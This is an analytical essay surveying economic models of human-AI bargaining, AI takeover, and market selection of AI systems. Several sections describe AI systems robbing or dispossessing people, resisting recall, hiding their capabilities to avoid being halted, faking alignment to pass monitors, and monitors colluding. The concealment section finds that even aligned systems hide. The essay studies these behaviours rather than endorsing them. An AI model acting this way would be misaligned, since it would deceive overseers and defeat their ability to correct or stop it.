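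Schelling suggests that parties who don't trust each other can sometimes divide a large bargain into small steps, so that neither risks much at a time. People could extend an AI system's powers this way and watch how it uses them. The step that makes the system self-sufficient is the difficult one, because after it people could no longer take back the powers they had given.

### Thompson's model of trade and theft

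In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling describes diplomacy as a kind of bargaining in which each side partly controls what the other wants, and each can get more through compromise or exchange than by taking things and ignoring the other's wishes. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026, first written in 2025), the economist Henry Thompson asks whether a superintelligence could ever be in this position with people. He models a system that gives no weight to human welfare and wants to make as many paperclips as possible. The system needs zinc, which people own, and it can either buy or steal it. Thompson considers four cases, each meant to leave people in a weaker position than the one before.

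**People can punish the system.** The system first chooses whether to trade or steal, and people then decide whether to punish a theft. They might fine the system, limit its electricity and computing power, or keep a bond it had posted for good behaviour (a hostage in Williamson's sense). The system does best if it steals and escapes punishment, and worst if people punish it. People will punish a theft only if doing so would harm them less than the theft did. The system can predict this, so it trades if the threat of punishment is credible and otherwise steals.

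In this case people keep their lives, their freedom and most of their income. They may still lose small amounts that aren't worth the cost of recovering, which Thompson compares to the crime that every society tolerates. But a system that stole a little from everyone could become very rich. The people in Thompson's scenario also notice every theft, whereas OpenAI took weeks to understand what its own agents were doing.

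Punishment no longer works because the local system is too strong, but the system has rival superintelligences that are equally strong. If it takes everything, people can move their zinc production to a rival that takes less. It can avoid this by skimming, which means taking little enough that people stay.

Suppose it gets *S* from taking everything, *T* in each period from skimming, and *s* in each period after people have left. It values income one period from now at a fraction *δ* of income today, so a higher *δ* means more patience. Skimming for ever is worth *T*/(1 − *δ*), while stealing is worth *S* + *sδ*/(1 − *δ*). The system therefore skims when

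*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The right-hand side is what the system gives up today by skimming, and the left-hand side is what it would lose later by stealing, discounted for the delay. If *S* is 100, *T* is 60 and *s* is 20, the system skims as long as *δ* is at least 0.5.

People lose income in this case but can still leave, which protects the rest of what they have. This protection depends on the superintelligences competing with each other. If they agreed not to accept one another's refugees, people would have nowhere to go.

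**If the system has no rivals**, people are trapped, but they will make less zinc next year if it takes everything. It does better by taxing them and leaving enough to make work worthwhile. The condition has the same form, but *T* is now the tax and *s* is what the system can take once people have lost their reason to produce. Thompson follows the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a secure hold on a country has an interest in its prosperity. Thompson calls such a superintelligence a "rational autocrat".

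Here people keep their lives and part of what they produce, but not their freedom. In Thompson's model they have no choices to make. He accepts that the same logic covers slavery. A patient slave-owner would provide food, healthcare and education if they raised output, and would avoid torture if it lowered output. This logic doesn't protect anyone who costs more to keep than they produce. Thompson suggests that the ruler might limit its own powers, for example with a fixed tax rate, so that people would feel safe enough to produce more. But nobody could enforce the limit if the ruler later changed its mind.

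Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. This is reasonable for one that already rules the world, but a system that its developer could retrain next month has much less reason to wait. It may therefore be impatient for as long as people can recall it.

He also warns against designing AI systems to care only about the near future, which some researchers hope would make them less likely to seek power. In his model, such a system would grab everything at once, but he assumes it is already strong enough to do so. If a takeover takes years, a system that cares only about the next five minutes has no reason to begin one, so the proposal still makes sense for systems that depend on people.

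A more serious problem is that the argument requires people's work to remain valuable. Thompson argues that it will, because even a superintelligence that was better than people at making zinc might have more important things to think about. But if machines could take over people's mines, *s* would rise, because the system would still get zinc after robbing everyone. If *s* rose from 20 to 50 in the example above, the system would tax people only if *δ* were at least 0.8. If *s* reached 60, the same as the tax, the system would rob people however patient it was.

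**The system has no long-term stake in people.** It has only one chance to take zinc from them, perhaps because many superintelligences have weak claims to the same zinc. Thompson borrows his answer from a study of bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule. People produce only enough zinc for themselves, so there is almost nothing to steal. If the system wants more, it has to pay in advance, and people then produce what they promised because the system would take what they have if they didn't.

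The system will pay for zinc if trading for it, even with the delay, is worth at least as much as ignoring people. For example, if trade would be worth 100 to the system without the delay and ignoring people would be worth 40, it pays as long as it values zinc delivered later at 40 percent or more of zinc delivered now. Otherwise it leaves people alone at subsistence level.

Thompson calls this his bleakest case and says people are worse off in it than under the autocrat. The payoffs in his model don't support this, because people who are paid in advance get their best outcome. They do so well because he gives them options that a real superintelligence could take away. They can refuse to produce a surplus, and the system can't force them to work. They can also survive without trade, which billions of people who rely on industrial farming and transport for food could not do.

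| Case | Lives | Freedom | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can punish it | Protected if punishment is credible | Protected if punishment is credible | Protected, except against small thefts |
| It has rivals | Protected if it is patient | People can leave for a rival | People lose part of it |
| It has no rivals | Protected if it is patient and their work is worth the cost | Not protected | People keep enough to go on working |
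| It has no long-term stake in people | Protected if people can live without trade | Protected only if it can't force them to work | Full payment if it is patient, subsistence if not |

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only when people can't punish the system, they can't escape and the system is impatient. His conclusion holds only while the system wants something that people produce. He briefly discusses a self-sufficient system, which he says would have little reason to steal but might harm people as a side effect of its other activities. He suggests that people could bribe it to stop, but it isn't clear what they could offer a system that needs nothing from them.

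At that point people's survival might depend on how much the AI would lose by sparing them. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay about an AI that is indifferent to people, guesses that killing everyone would increase the resources available to an AI by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. If these guesses are roughly right, a system that cared about people even slightly might let them live after it no longer needed them.

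## How much bargaining power dependence gives humans

An AI system that needs people has a reason to keep them alive, but it could still leave them worse off than before it existed. Thompson's autocrat, for instance, lets people keep only enough to go on working. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, applies a higher standard by asking when people would be better off than they were before AI.

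Mohseni tests the hope that people and AI systems will go on needing each other, so that the relationship stays good for both sides whatever the AI cares about. Biologists call a relationship that benefits both sides a mutualism. Mohseni concludes that mutual need can support a mutualism for a time, but that the mutualism fails as AI systems become independent. After that, people keep benefiting only if AI systems care about them.

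### Two benchmarks

The pre-AI baseline is how well off people were before AI. The disagreement point is how well off they would be if bargaining with the AI failed. Bargaining guarantees people only the disagreement point, since they will accept any deal that is better than no deal.

A shopkeeper who pays a gang to leave his shop alone is better off than if the gang burned it down, but worse off than if the gang had never come to town. People could likewise peacefully accept an AI's terms even if those terms left them poorer than before, because refusing would make them poorer still. Even without a war, an AI that outbids people for land and energy reduces what they would have without a deal.

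### The model

People and the AI divide a fixed amount of resources, set at 1. People get a share *x* and the AI gets the rest. People's welfare is

1 − exp(−*sx*),

where *s* is how productive resources are in human hands. Welfare starts at 0 and rises towards 1, with each extra bit of resources adding less than the last. Before AI, people have everything and *s* is 1, which puts the baseline at about 0.63. AI makes people more productive. If it raises *s* to 5, they can reach 0.63 with only a fifth of the resources.

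The AI has a goal of its own and produces *κ*(1 − *x*) towards it, as long as people get enough to keep their labour, institutions and infrastructure going. If they get less, the AI's output falls to a fraction *θ* of what it would have been. This fraction ranges from 0, where the AI produces nothing without people, to 1, where it loses nothing when they stop helping. The AI's payoff is (1 − *α*) times its output plus *α* times people's welfare.

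The values in the table are for illustration and are not estimates.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | Share of resources that people get | Set by bargaining |
| *x*ₕ | Share that makes people as well off as before AI | 0.2 |
| *x̄* | Share that keeps human labour and institutions going | 0.1 |
| *θ* | The AI's independence from people | 0 to 1 |
| *κ* | Capability, or the AI's output per unit of resources | 10 or 100 |
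| *α* | Alignment, or the weight the AI gives to people's welfare | 0 at first |
| *δ* | Fraction of their pre-AI welfare that people lose if bargaining fails | 0.5 |
| *γ* | Fraction of its full output that the AI loses if bargaining fails | 0 at first |
| *p* | The AI's bargaining power | 0 to 1 |

### What an uncaring AI would pay

Suppose the AI doesn't care about people, so *α* is 0. If it takes everything and works alone, it produces *κθ*. If it gives people a share *x* of at least *x̄*, which is enough to keep them working, it is left with *κ*(1 − *x*). It therefore gains from cooperation only if *x* is less than 1 − *θ*. A share below *x̄* doesn't benefit the AI, because it would give up output and still lose people's help.

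People are better off than before AI only if *x* is more than *x*ₕ. A share that suits both sides exists only if

*θ* < 1 − max(*x̄*, *x*ₕ).

In the example, the larger of *x̄* and *x*ₕ is 0.2, so the limit is *θ* = 0.8. If the AI is half independent (*θ* = 0.5), any share between 0.2 and 0.5 benefits both sides. If *θ* is 0.85, the AI will pay at most 0.15. That is enough to keep people working, but their welfare is then at most 0.53, so they are worse off than before the AI existed even though it still needs them.

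The condition depends on the share of an AI's output that relies on people, not on how capable the AI is. An AI that is ten times as capable loses ten times as much output when people stop helping, but it also produces ten times as much on its own.

This limit is different from Cotra's self-sufficiency. AI systems that could barely keep themselves running without people would have a *θ* only slightly above zero, so they would still gain a great deal from cooperation. Once an AI is self-sufficient, it could kill everyone without destroying itself. But people can keep some bargaining power long after that, until their help is worth less to the AI than the share they need.

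### Why being needed is not enough

Even if some deal would benefit people, they may not get it. In Mohseni's model, each side's gain from a deal is how much better it does than if the two sides failed to agree. They choose the share that maximises the product of these gains, with each gain weighted by that side's bargaining power. Bargaining power stands for advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to make firm commitments.

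Suppose conflict would halve people's welfare, from 0.63 to 0.32, and the AI is half independent. The terms then depend heavily on *p*.

| AI's bargaining power | People's share | People's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.63 (the pre-AI baseline) |
| 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Nearly 1 | 0.10 | 0.39 |

In the bottom row, the AI gives people only enough to keep them working. They accept because accepting leaves them with 0.39 and refusing leaves them with 0.32. The result would be the same even if the AI depended on them completely, because a breakdown would still hurt them more than the bad deal. If conflict did them no harm, they could refuse anything below 0.63.

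Mohseni tested more than 16,000 combinations of parameter values. Without alignment, a deal that would benefit both sides existed in 62 percent of them, but people got one in only 37 percent. These figures depend on the ranges he chose, so they are not probabilities. He also traced one possible path on which the AI's independence, its bargaining power and the harm conflict does to people all rise together. On that path, people fell below their baseline when the AI was only about a third independent.

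Today's systems have very little bargaining power of this kind, because a developer can retrain a system that holds out for better terms. The model applies to AI systems that people can no longer correct, or can correct only with great difficulty. As long as people can still recall AI systems, that ability is more valuable to them than AI's dependence on them, because it means the two sides don't have to bargain at all.

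### The cost people can impose

People may also have leverage because they can do damage. They might cut power lines or destroy data centres, for example, even if the AI no longer needed them to run either. If a failed bargain would cost the AI a fraction *γ* of its full output, a deal that leaves people above their baseline is possible when

max(*x̄*, *x*ₕ) < 1 − *θ* + *γ*.

A fully independent AI would then leave people as well off as before only if a conflict would destroy more than a fifth of its full output. If people can destroy 3 units of output, they have enough leverage over an AI with *κ* = 10, which would lose 30 percent of its output. They no longer have enough if *κ* rises to 100, because the same damage is then only 3 percent. People could keep this leverage only if their ability to do damage grew along with the AI.

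Mohseni doesn't count such an arrangement as a mutualism, because the AI would be better off without people. It would pay them to leave it alone, as a shopkeeper pays protection money to a gang.

### How much an independent AI would have to care

When *θ* reaches 1 and people can't make the AI worse off, everything it leaves them reduces its output. They then stay above their baseline only if the AI values their welfare for its own sake.

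If the AI has all the bargaining power, it picks the division it likes best. Giving people slightly more costs it (1 − *α*)*κ* per unit of resources and gains it *α* times the increase in their welfare. At the share that restores their baseline, this increase is 5/*e*, or about 1.84 per unit. The AI goes beyond that share only if

*α* > *κ*/(*κ* + 1.84).

The requirement may be lower if the AI has less bargaining power, but Mohseni shows that it can't fall below *κx*ₕ/(*κx*ₕ + 0.63). The table gives both figures.

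| Capability *κ* | Least alignment needed under any bargaining power | Alignment needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

The alignment figure of 0.84 depends on the units used for the AI's output and people's welfare in the model, so it doesn't mean that 84 percent of the AI's values are good. Mohseni relies only on the fact that the required alignment rises towards 1.

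Developers would also have to train the AI to care about the right thing. Suppose it cares about a measurable substitute for people's welfare, such as how satisfied they say they are, and only half of that measure follows their real welfare. Under Mohseni's formula, an AI with a nominal alignment of 0.98 would then bargain as if its alignment were 0.96, which is too low when *κ* is 100.

### Insatiable goals

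The requirement approaches 1 only if the AI's goals are insatiable. Mohseni calls goals insatiable if, as the AI becomes more capable, the value of an extra unit of resources to the AI grows without limit relative to its value to people. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible might fit this definition, but one that wants to run a single factory well would not.

This is the weakest of Mohseni's assumptions. Instrumental convergence doesn't establish it, because trained systems may not have open-ended goals. When he dropped the assumption, none of his combinations required an alignment of 0.9 or more. In the cases where the AI was strongest, the median required alignment fell from 0.98 to 0.51.

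Growth could weaken the assumption too. If *s* rises tenfold to 50 while *κ* rises from 10 to 100, the alignment needed stays at 0.84, because people could then live as well as before on a fiftieth of the resources. Mohseni grants this but answers that technology can reduce people's need for land, food and energy only up to a point, while pursuing an open-ended goal can use any amount of resources.

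Matthew Barnett thinks an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) and the discussion below it, he compares people in such a future to today's hunter-gatherers. Modern societies could easily destroy hunter-gatherers, but these groups control so little that hardly anyone's plans require it. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies would have a reason to oppose them.

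Barnett anticipates the objection that people might be more like wild animals, which suffer when someone clears a forest even though nobody meant to hurt them. He replies that people, unlike animals, can negotiate and make agreements, and that they may eventually enhance their own abilities.

Mohseni accepts part of this argument. If the AI can get everything it wants without taking anything people have, then *δ* is 0 and people keep their baseline even after they lose all their leverage. The disagreement is about whether the AI will want what people have. Barnett's comparison is less comforting on this point, because farmers and states wanted hunter-gatherers' land and took most of it.

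People might value being able to correct the AI, as well as food and comfort. The AI then has to care about them enough to accept correction, even if its own goal is limited. Suppose control makes up a fifth of people's welfare, and they would use full control to override an otherwise successful AI 60 percent of the time. In Mohseni's model, an AI with all the bargaining power then needs an alignment of at least 0.75 to accept correction. More effective oversight raises the alignment required.

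### Whether capability brings independence

Mohseni assumes that AI systems become more independent as they become more capable. His model doesn't show this, and capability can increase without independence. If Lee is right about robots, AI could become far more capable over the next twenty years and still depend heavily on people's physical work.

The main condition would then continue to hold, because it doesn't depend on the AI's capability. But the AI's bargaining power could still rise. A brilliant AI that needed electricians might be very good at getting them to work for little pay. So if Lee's forecast is right, humans would be better protected against extermination than against a bad deal.

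New kinds of work might also keep people useful, as they did after earlier waves of automation. But the United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work, as Mohseni points out, and horses survive there largely because people like them.

Mohseni discusses a different argument, made by the economics writer Noah Smith in 2024, that most people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better than they are at everything. Smith's argument rests on comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than her assistant still gains by leaving the typing to him, because an hour of legal work is worth more than an hour of typing. If the amount of AI is limited, its owners should likewise use it where it adds most and leave other jobs to people.

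Comparative advantage gives people something to sell, which in Mohseni's terms means that *θ* is below 1, but it doesn't guarantee a good price. For that, people's help in the example has to be worth more than a fifth of the AI's full output. If it is worth only a tenth, the AI may still employ everyone, but their welfare can't exceed 0.39.

Smith himself noted an important exception: if energy can be turned into more computing power, it might be profitable to starve people and use the energy for AI. The owner of a data centre might be able to turn farmland into a solar farm and more AI, an option the lawyer lacks because she can't turn her assistant's food into another lawyer. Smith's argument therefore depends on some limit on AI that its owners can't remove by taking resources from people.

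### Who holds a chokepoint

In the model so far, humanity is one party that can withhold everything it supplies. In reality, an AI would buy power from one company and chips from another. If several identical groups of people can supply the same input, they will undercut each other until each gets only its disagreement payoff, however badly the AI needs the input.

Leverage belongs to whoever controls a chokepoint, an input that the AI can get from only one supplier or one united group. ASML is in this position in chipmaking. Electricians lack this leverage, although data centres need them just as much, because a developer can hire other electricians. They could create a chokepoint by forming a union that controlled all the skilled labour, but the union would have to stop workers elsewhere from taking the jobs.

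Mohseni gives an example in which 5 percent of people control what an AI with *κ* = 100 depends on. This group stays above its baseline until *θ* reaches about 0.92, even if the AI has no alignment. For everyone else to stay above their baseline, the AI needs an alignment of 0.81 when *θ* is 0.5 and 0.96 when *θ* is 0.9.

The size of this gap comes largely from assumptions. Mohseni assumes that the majority has less bargaining power than the elite and would lose 80 percent of its welfare in a conflict, compared with 20 percent for the elite. If the majority had the elite's figures, it would need no alignment at *θ* = 0.5. But it is reasonable to assume that people whom the AI can easily replace will be in a weak bargaining position.

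Some governments and researchers hope to control AI through its supply of chips. This might give them leverage, but the benefits would go first to whoever controlled the supply. An AI could buy off a small group, as Cortés did with his promises to the rulers of Tlaxcala. Whether everyone else stayed above their baseline would depend on how the people who controlled the chips treated them.

### Promises that a stronger AI can break

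If people used their leverage now to get promises for later, those promises would be hard to believe, because a party that is growing stronger can demand better terms once it has the strength. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and Schelling's country on the verge of an irresistible weapon has it too.

In Mohseni's version, people and the AI first make an agreement. People can then halt the AI's development and keep the existing terms, or let it continue and bargain again with a stronger AI. They halt if they expect the new terms to be worse. Halting may be a loss for both sides, since the stronger AI could produce enough to make everyone better off if people could trust it to share.

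In one example, AI capability rises from 2 to 100 between the two bargains, and the share of their welfare that people would lose in a conflict rises from 20 to 80 percent. Mohseni varied the AI's later independence and bargaining power across cases. With no alignment, people stopped in 65 percent of the cases even though both sides could have gained by continuing. That share was 86 percent at an alignment of 0.8, 43 percent at 0.99, and zero at 0.998.

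A moderately aligned AI makes the problem worse because it treats people well at first. In the example, it gives them all the resources in the first period, so they have more to lose by letting it become stronger.

A binding promise from the AI would solve the problem, but it would have to be enforceable against an AI that may later outthink its enforcers. People would also have to get the promise early, because the AI will concede less later. The Tlaxcalans made their deal with Cortés while he still needed them, and even they had trouble holding the Spaniards to it.

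In the model, people can stop the AI at will and keep the benefits they already have. This is optimistic, since the pauses of 2026 lasted weeks and Amodei thinks a general halt is infeasible. If people can't halt AI development when they want to, they may expect worse terms and have to accept them anyway.

### The incentive to conceal capability

People also need to know when to stop an AI. Suppose they would stop any AI they recognised as highly capable, because they couldn't tell whether it was aligned, but would let one that seemed weaker continue. A highly capable AI would then have a reason to seem weak.

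An AI system gains by hiding its ability if what it loses by hiding is less than the value of continuing multiplied by the chance of escaping detection. If continuing is worth 100 and tests catch nine in ten systems that hide, hiding is worthwhile whenever the loss is less than 10. Mohseni finds that all highly capable systems hide their ability as long as such systems are rare enough for people to keep trusting low test results. Aligned systems hide too, because they expect to help people if allowed to continue, so concealment is not evidence of misalignment in this model.

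The result depends on a narrow definition of alignment, in which Mohseni's aligned AI cares about people's welfare but has no commitment to honesty or to letting them decide. An AI with those commitments would show what it could do and accept being stopped. The result also depends on people halting the AI whether it is honest or they catch it hiding what it can do, so being caught leaves it no worse off than being honest.

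Mohseni recommends that the decision to halt not depend on capability alone. This would give capable AI systems less reason to hide their abilities, but people would also have to judge the systems' alignment, which is harder to test. Lo and Zhao worry about systems that look aligned to avoid punishment. Systems trying to avoid a halt based on capability would also have to look incapable, which would mean giving up some useful work while they waited.

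### Contracts and property for AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Salib and the philosopher Goldstein propose changing the law so that AI systems have more to gain from peace. They argue that as long as the law treats a capable misaligned system as its owner's property, the system has good reason to resist recall, and people have good reason to strike first. They use invented payoffs to illustrate the problem.

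| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **The AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma because, whatever the other side does, each side gets more by attacking. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

A right not to be deleted may not be enough to stop an AI from fighting. Suppose people still make the AI work for them but treat it better, which raises its payoff from 0 to 1,500 and lowers theirs from 5,000 to 3,500. The AI then does better by obeying than by fighting, which would get it 1,000. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such transfer would work, because people couldn't give the AI more than 1,000 and still keep more than the 3,000 they get from leaving it alone.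 The AI would also expect people to withdraw the right eventually, because honouring it lowers their payoff.

Salib and Goldstein favor giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue, which companies already have. An AI might supply a cancer treatment in return for computing power to use for its own goals. Both sides would gain, so neither would have to be generous. A contract not to destroy each other would be unenforceable, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue. But many small contracts are enforceable, and over time the value of future trade could exceed anything either side might gain by attacking.

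This approach is a serious reply to the commitment problem because it replaces one large promise with many small ones. Barnett also supports it, arguing that an AI that can openly earn what it wants has less need to deceive people. Byrnes objects that any legal limit leaves some things an AI wants out of reach, so an AI that can own property will still look for ways to break the law undetected when it would gain from doing so.

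The proposal would also give an AI part of the base it now lacks. An AI that could own chips and pay for power and repairs would be harder to recall, and it could invest its earnings in robots that made it independent of humans. The rights would give it a reason to keep the peace, but they might also make that reason disappear sooner.

*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AI systems should have an inalienable right to own their weights and the computing power they need to exist. A developer could then no longer retrain a system without its consent. The paper predicts that AI systems would stay loyal to this arrangement partly because it would protect them from one another.

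Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to moderately powerful AI systems, which are roughly as capable as people, give or take a wide margin. They accept that much stronger systems may neither need people nor have reason to fear them, though they expect comparative advantage to keep people useful for longer than many assume. In Mohseni's model, however, the gains from trade shrink to nothing as *θ* approaches 1, and so does the reason to honour a contract. A court could still protect people if it could punish the AI severely enough. But by then it might need AI systems to enforce its rulings, and those systems would have to want to protect people.

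Barnett thinks AI systems might, out of self-interest, support rules that protect less capable agents, because today's systems could one day be as weak compared with later ones as people are compared with them. Byrnes replies that people mostly follow such norms because they care what others think of them, and that AI systems without this motive would need someone strong enough to enforce the rules. AI systems might also all gain by agreeing to take what people own. The rules would protect people only if AI systems could not exclude people from them without putting themselves at risk.

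## Whether market selection favours AI systems that serve people

Contracts and threats influence an AI system that weighs its options. But companies also select among many systems, copying and changing the ones that sell and retiring the rest. If serving people helped a system spread, later systems might treat people well without choosing to.

The hope that machines will treat people kindly because they depend on them predates computers. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, wrote to a Christchurch newspaper about machines as a new form of life. He expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He reasoned that machines would treat people kindly because "their existence is as dependent upon ours as ours is upon the lower animals", according to the text of the letter in *A First Year in Canterbury Settlement With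 Other Early Essays*.

The comparison is less comforting than it sounds, since Butler also claimed that human meat-eating had made animals happier. In *Erewhon* (1872), he repeated the argument but attributed it to people who accept "so dishonourable a future". Biology gives further reason for caution. Most complex cells contain mitochondria, which descend from once independent bacteria, and keep them because they need them. Mohseni cites a single-celled organism, *Monocercomonoides*, that lost its mitochondria after it acquired a chemical pathway that made them unnecessary.

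Butler's argument also leaves out competition between machines. If people maintain every machine equally well, a machine that puts effort into being kind gains no advantage over its rivals. In November 2026, Lo and Zhao published a model of when kindness would be worth the effort for a machine.

### Serving people as insurance

The model tracks lineages of AI systems. A lineage, such as one company's model family, is a set of copies that share a design. Each copy represents a fixed amount of computing power. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes three months to a year.

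In a normal cycle, each copy earns enough to pay for *m* copies in the next one. A copy can spend a fraction *c* of its earnings on a service to people, such as public health work, which leaves enough for *m*(1 − *c*) copies. Lo and Zhao call a copy that does this aligned and one that doesn't self-directed, but these terms describe only what the copy does, since the model doesn't include goals or plans.

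Copies in a lineage share weights, data centres and suppliers, so one fault can stop them all at once, which happens with probability *p* in each cycle. Afterwards the lineage can restore *a* copies for each one it had, and each copy that people help yields another *h*. People help an aligned copy with probability *s* and a self-directed copy with probability 1 − *s*. If *s* is 1, people help only copies that served them, and if *s* is 0.5, they are equally likely to help a copy whether or not it served them.

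Suppose a fraction *f* of the copies serves people. The lineage's long-run growth per cycle is then

*p* ln[*a* + (1 − *s*)*h* + *f*(2*s* − 1)*h*] + (1 − *p*) ln[*m*(1 − *fc*)].

The first term covers shared failures and the second covers normal cycles. The expression uses logarithms because growth compounds, so no number of good cycles can make up for one that leaves no copies.

For example, suppose shared failures occur in 5 percent of cycles, service costs 10 percent of earnings, *m* is 2 and *h* is 1. People target their help perfectly, and the lineage can't restore itself.

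| Copies that serve people | Growth in a normal cycle | Growth in a shared failure | Long-run growth per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | × 2 | × 0 | Extinct at the first failure |
| Half | × 1.9 | × 0.5 | × 1.78 |
| All | × 1.8 | × 1 | × 1.75 |

The purely selfish lineage leads until the first failure and then disappears. Serving people slows a lineage's growth in every normal cycle but helps it survive failures. In this example, it is best for half of the copies to serve people, because that keeps the lineage alive and slows its growth less than having every copy serve people.

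The insurance works only because people favour the copies that served them. A lineage that made everyone richer would also enrich the people who maintain its competitors, so it would gain no advantage over them by benefiting humanity in general.

### How accurate people must be, and how dependent the AI

The share of service that selection favours is

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *a*/*h*)/(2*s* − 1),

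or 0 if the formula gives a negative number and 1 if it gives more than 1. The first part is the value of the insurance. The rest is what the lineage loses by buying insurance it could have had for nothing, either because people help self-directed copies by mistake or because it can restore itself.

In the example above, suppose people are right nine times out of ten and the lineage's own capacity for repair is a tenth of theirs. The favoured share then falls from 50 to 26 percent. Service disappears altogether unless people's accuracy satisfies

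*s* > [*p* + (1 − *p*)*c*(1 + *a*/*h*)]/[2*p* + (1 − *p*)*c*].

For a given accuracy, the limit on self-repair is

*a*/*h* < (2*s* − 1)*p*/[(1 − *p*)*c*] − (1 − *s*).

The table applies both limits to a service that costs 10 percent of earnings.

| Chance of a shared failure per cycle | Highest possible share of service | Accuracy needed without self-repair | Self-repair that ends service under perfect accuracy |
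|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 74% | 53% of human capacity |
| 2% | 20% | 86% | 20% of human capacity |
| 1% | 10% | 92% | 10% of human capacity |

More reliable AI therefore weakens the incentive to serve people, since a lineage that seldom fails gains little from insurance against failure. Selection can also stop favouring service long before AI systems are as good as people at repairs.

Nobody knows the true values. Lo and Zhao say they have no record of failures that fit their definition. When they drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative, selection favoured some service in 8 percent of them. Like Mohseni's percentages, that figure isn't a probability. The draws assumed no self-repair, which helps Butler's side of the argument.

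### How the protection wears away

A lineage might invest in repairing itself instead of serving people. Suppose service costs a tenth of a copy's earnings and brings an extra 0.9 restored copies after a failure, which is nine for each unit of earnings given up. Selection favours service if self-repair returns eight copies per unit, but if it returns ten, selection favours self-repair and drops service entirely. People might therefore see no gradual decline in service to warn them.

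Growth in the number of AI systems has a similar effect even if their technology doesn't improve. If people can restore only so many copies, each copy's share of their help shrinks as the population grows, while its own capacity stays the same. Service disappears permanently if the systems can keep growing in number without human help. Otherwise, failures reduce their numbers, and service may return. This dilution applies to help that only one data centre can use at a time, such as technicians and spare chips, but not to a software patch, which can repair a million copies as easily as one.

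People may also stop checking which systems deserve help, because checking takes effort and those who leave it to others still share the benefits. In the 5 percent example, if some people checked perfectly and the rest helped at random, 49 percent would have to check before selection favoured any service. Below that level, a person who started checking would get nothing for the effort. Above it, checking can spread if those who do it get some benefit that others don't, but it always dies out if everyone benefits equally.

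This last mechanism is the least convincing as Lo and Zhao model it, because they treat checking as a trait that people inherit and that spreads over human generations. Institutions can do the checking instead. People already pay for food inspectors through taxes, and they could pay for AI evaluators in the same way. But somebody has to set up and fund the evaluators, and every company or country has a reason to leave that to others.

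### What full dependence protects

Market selection may preserve some service to people, but not enough. In the model, aligned copies raise human population growth and self-directed copies lower it, and both effects increase as AI systems become more numerous relative to people. If selection favours less service than people need, a growing AI population can eventually make the human population shrink.

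If AI systems depend entirely on people to restore them, the human population never dwindles to zero. In one simulation, people needed 32 percent of AI copies to serve them, but selection favoured only 20 percent. The AI population grew and the human population fell. Each failure then destroyed more AI systems because fewer people were left to restore them. Eventually the AI population collapsed and the human population recovered. Later the AI population began to grow again.

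Heninger's argument relied on a system that foresees its own ruin and holds back. Here the systems don't hold back, and people survive because the systems crash first. This protection is weaker than it sounds, because the proof rules out a human population that approaches zero and stays there but allows one that repeatedly falls to very low levels. A real society might not recover from such a decline, even though the population in the equations does.

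This protection disappears if AI systems can restore themselves well enough to outgrow people without human help. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from one such starting point, changing only the timing of the failures. Within ten human generations, 52 percent of the runs reached a level of service that lets the human population keep growing. Early failures helped because they held down the number of AI systems while the human population, and with it people's capacity to help, was still increasing. In one run that went well, AI systems failed together five times in the first human generation, compared with once in a run that went badly.

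### When penalties stop misaligned variants

Mohseni, whose wider model concerns bargaining, reaches a similar condition through penalties. Suppose AI variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves people a share *x*, while a misaligned one leaves them nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability *q* and take away a fraction *σ* of its resources. It therefore keeps 1 − *σq* on average, while an aligned variant keeps 1 − *x*. Misaligned variants spread if

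*σq* < *x*.

If aligned variants leave people 20 percent of their resources and misaligned variants lose half of theirs when caught, monitors must catch more than 40 percent of misaligned variants for selection to favour aligned ones. If monitors catch only 30 percent, a misaligned variant keeps 85 percent of its resources on average, while an aligned one keeps 80 percent. If the penalty were all of a variant's resources, catching slightly more than 20 percent would be enough. If it were only a tenth, catching every misaligned variant would not be enough, because each would still keep 90 percent.

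The more that aligned AI systems leave to people, the more a misaligned one gains by keeping that share, so monitors have to catch a larger fraction of the misaligned ones. If aligned variants left people 40 percent instead of 20, monitors would have to catch more than 80 percent of the misaligned ones.

A penalty in this sense can be a customer leaving or a developer retiring a model, so the withdrawals of 2026 count. Permanent withdrawal is close to a total loss, which lowers the detection rate people need. A pause of a few weeks is a much smaller loss.

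The monitors may themselves be AI systems. If misaligned ones don't report each other, detection gets worse as they spread. Suppose monitors catch 80 percent of misaligned variants when such variants are rare, with the same 20 percent share and 50 percent penalty. Misaligned variants then die out if they start below half the population and take over if they start above it. If monitors catch only 50 percent when misaligned variants are rare, the tipping point falls to a fifth of the population. Mohseni therefore recommends using monitors from outside the population they watch.

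Penalties also have an upper limit, which this condition leaves out, because one that is too heavy risks favouring fakers. In Lo and Zhao's example, honest service reduces a system's growth by 10 percent, faking it by 15 percent and escaping human control by 20 percent. Monitors misjudge one system in ten. Honest service then does best only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent. Open selfishness does better below that range, and faking does better above it, because monitors penalise some honest systems by mistake while a faker in this model always passes.

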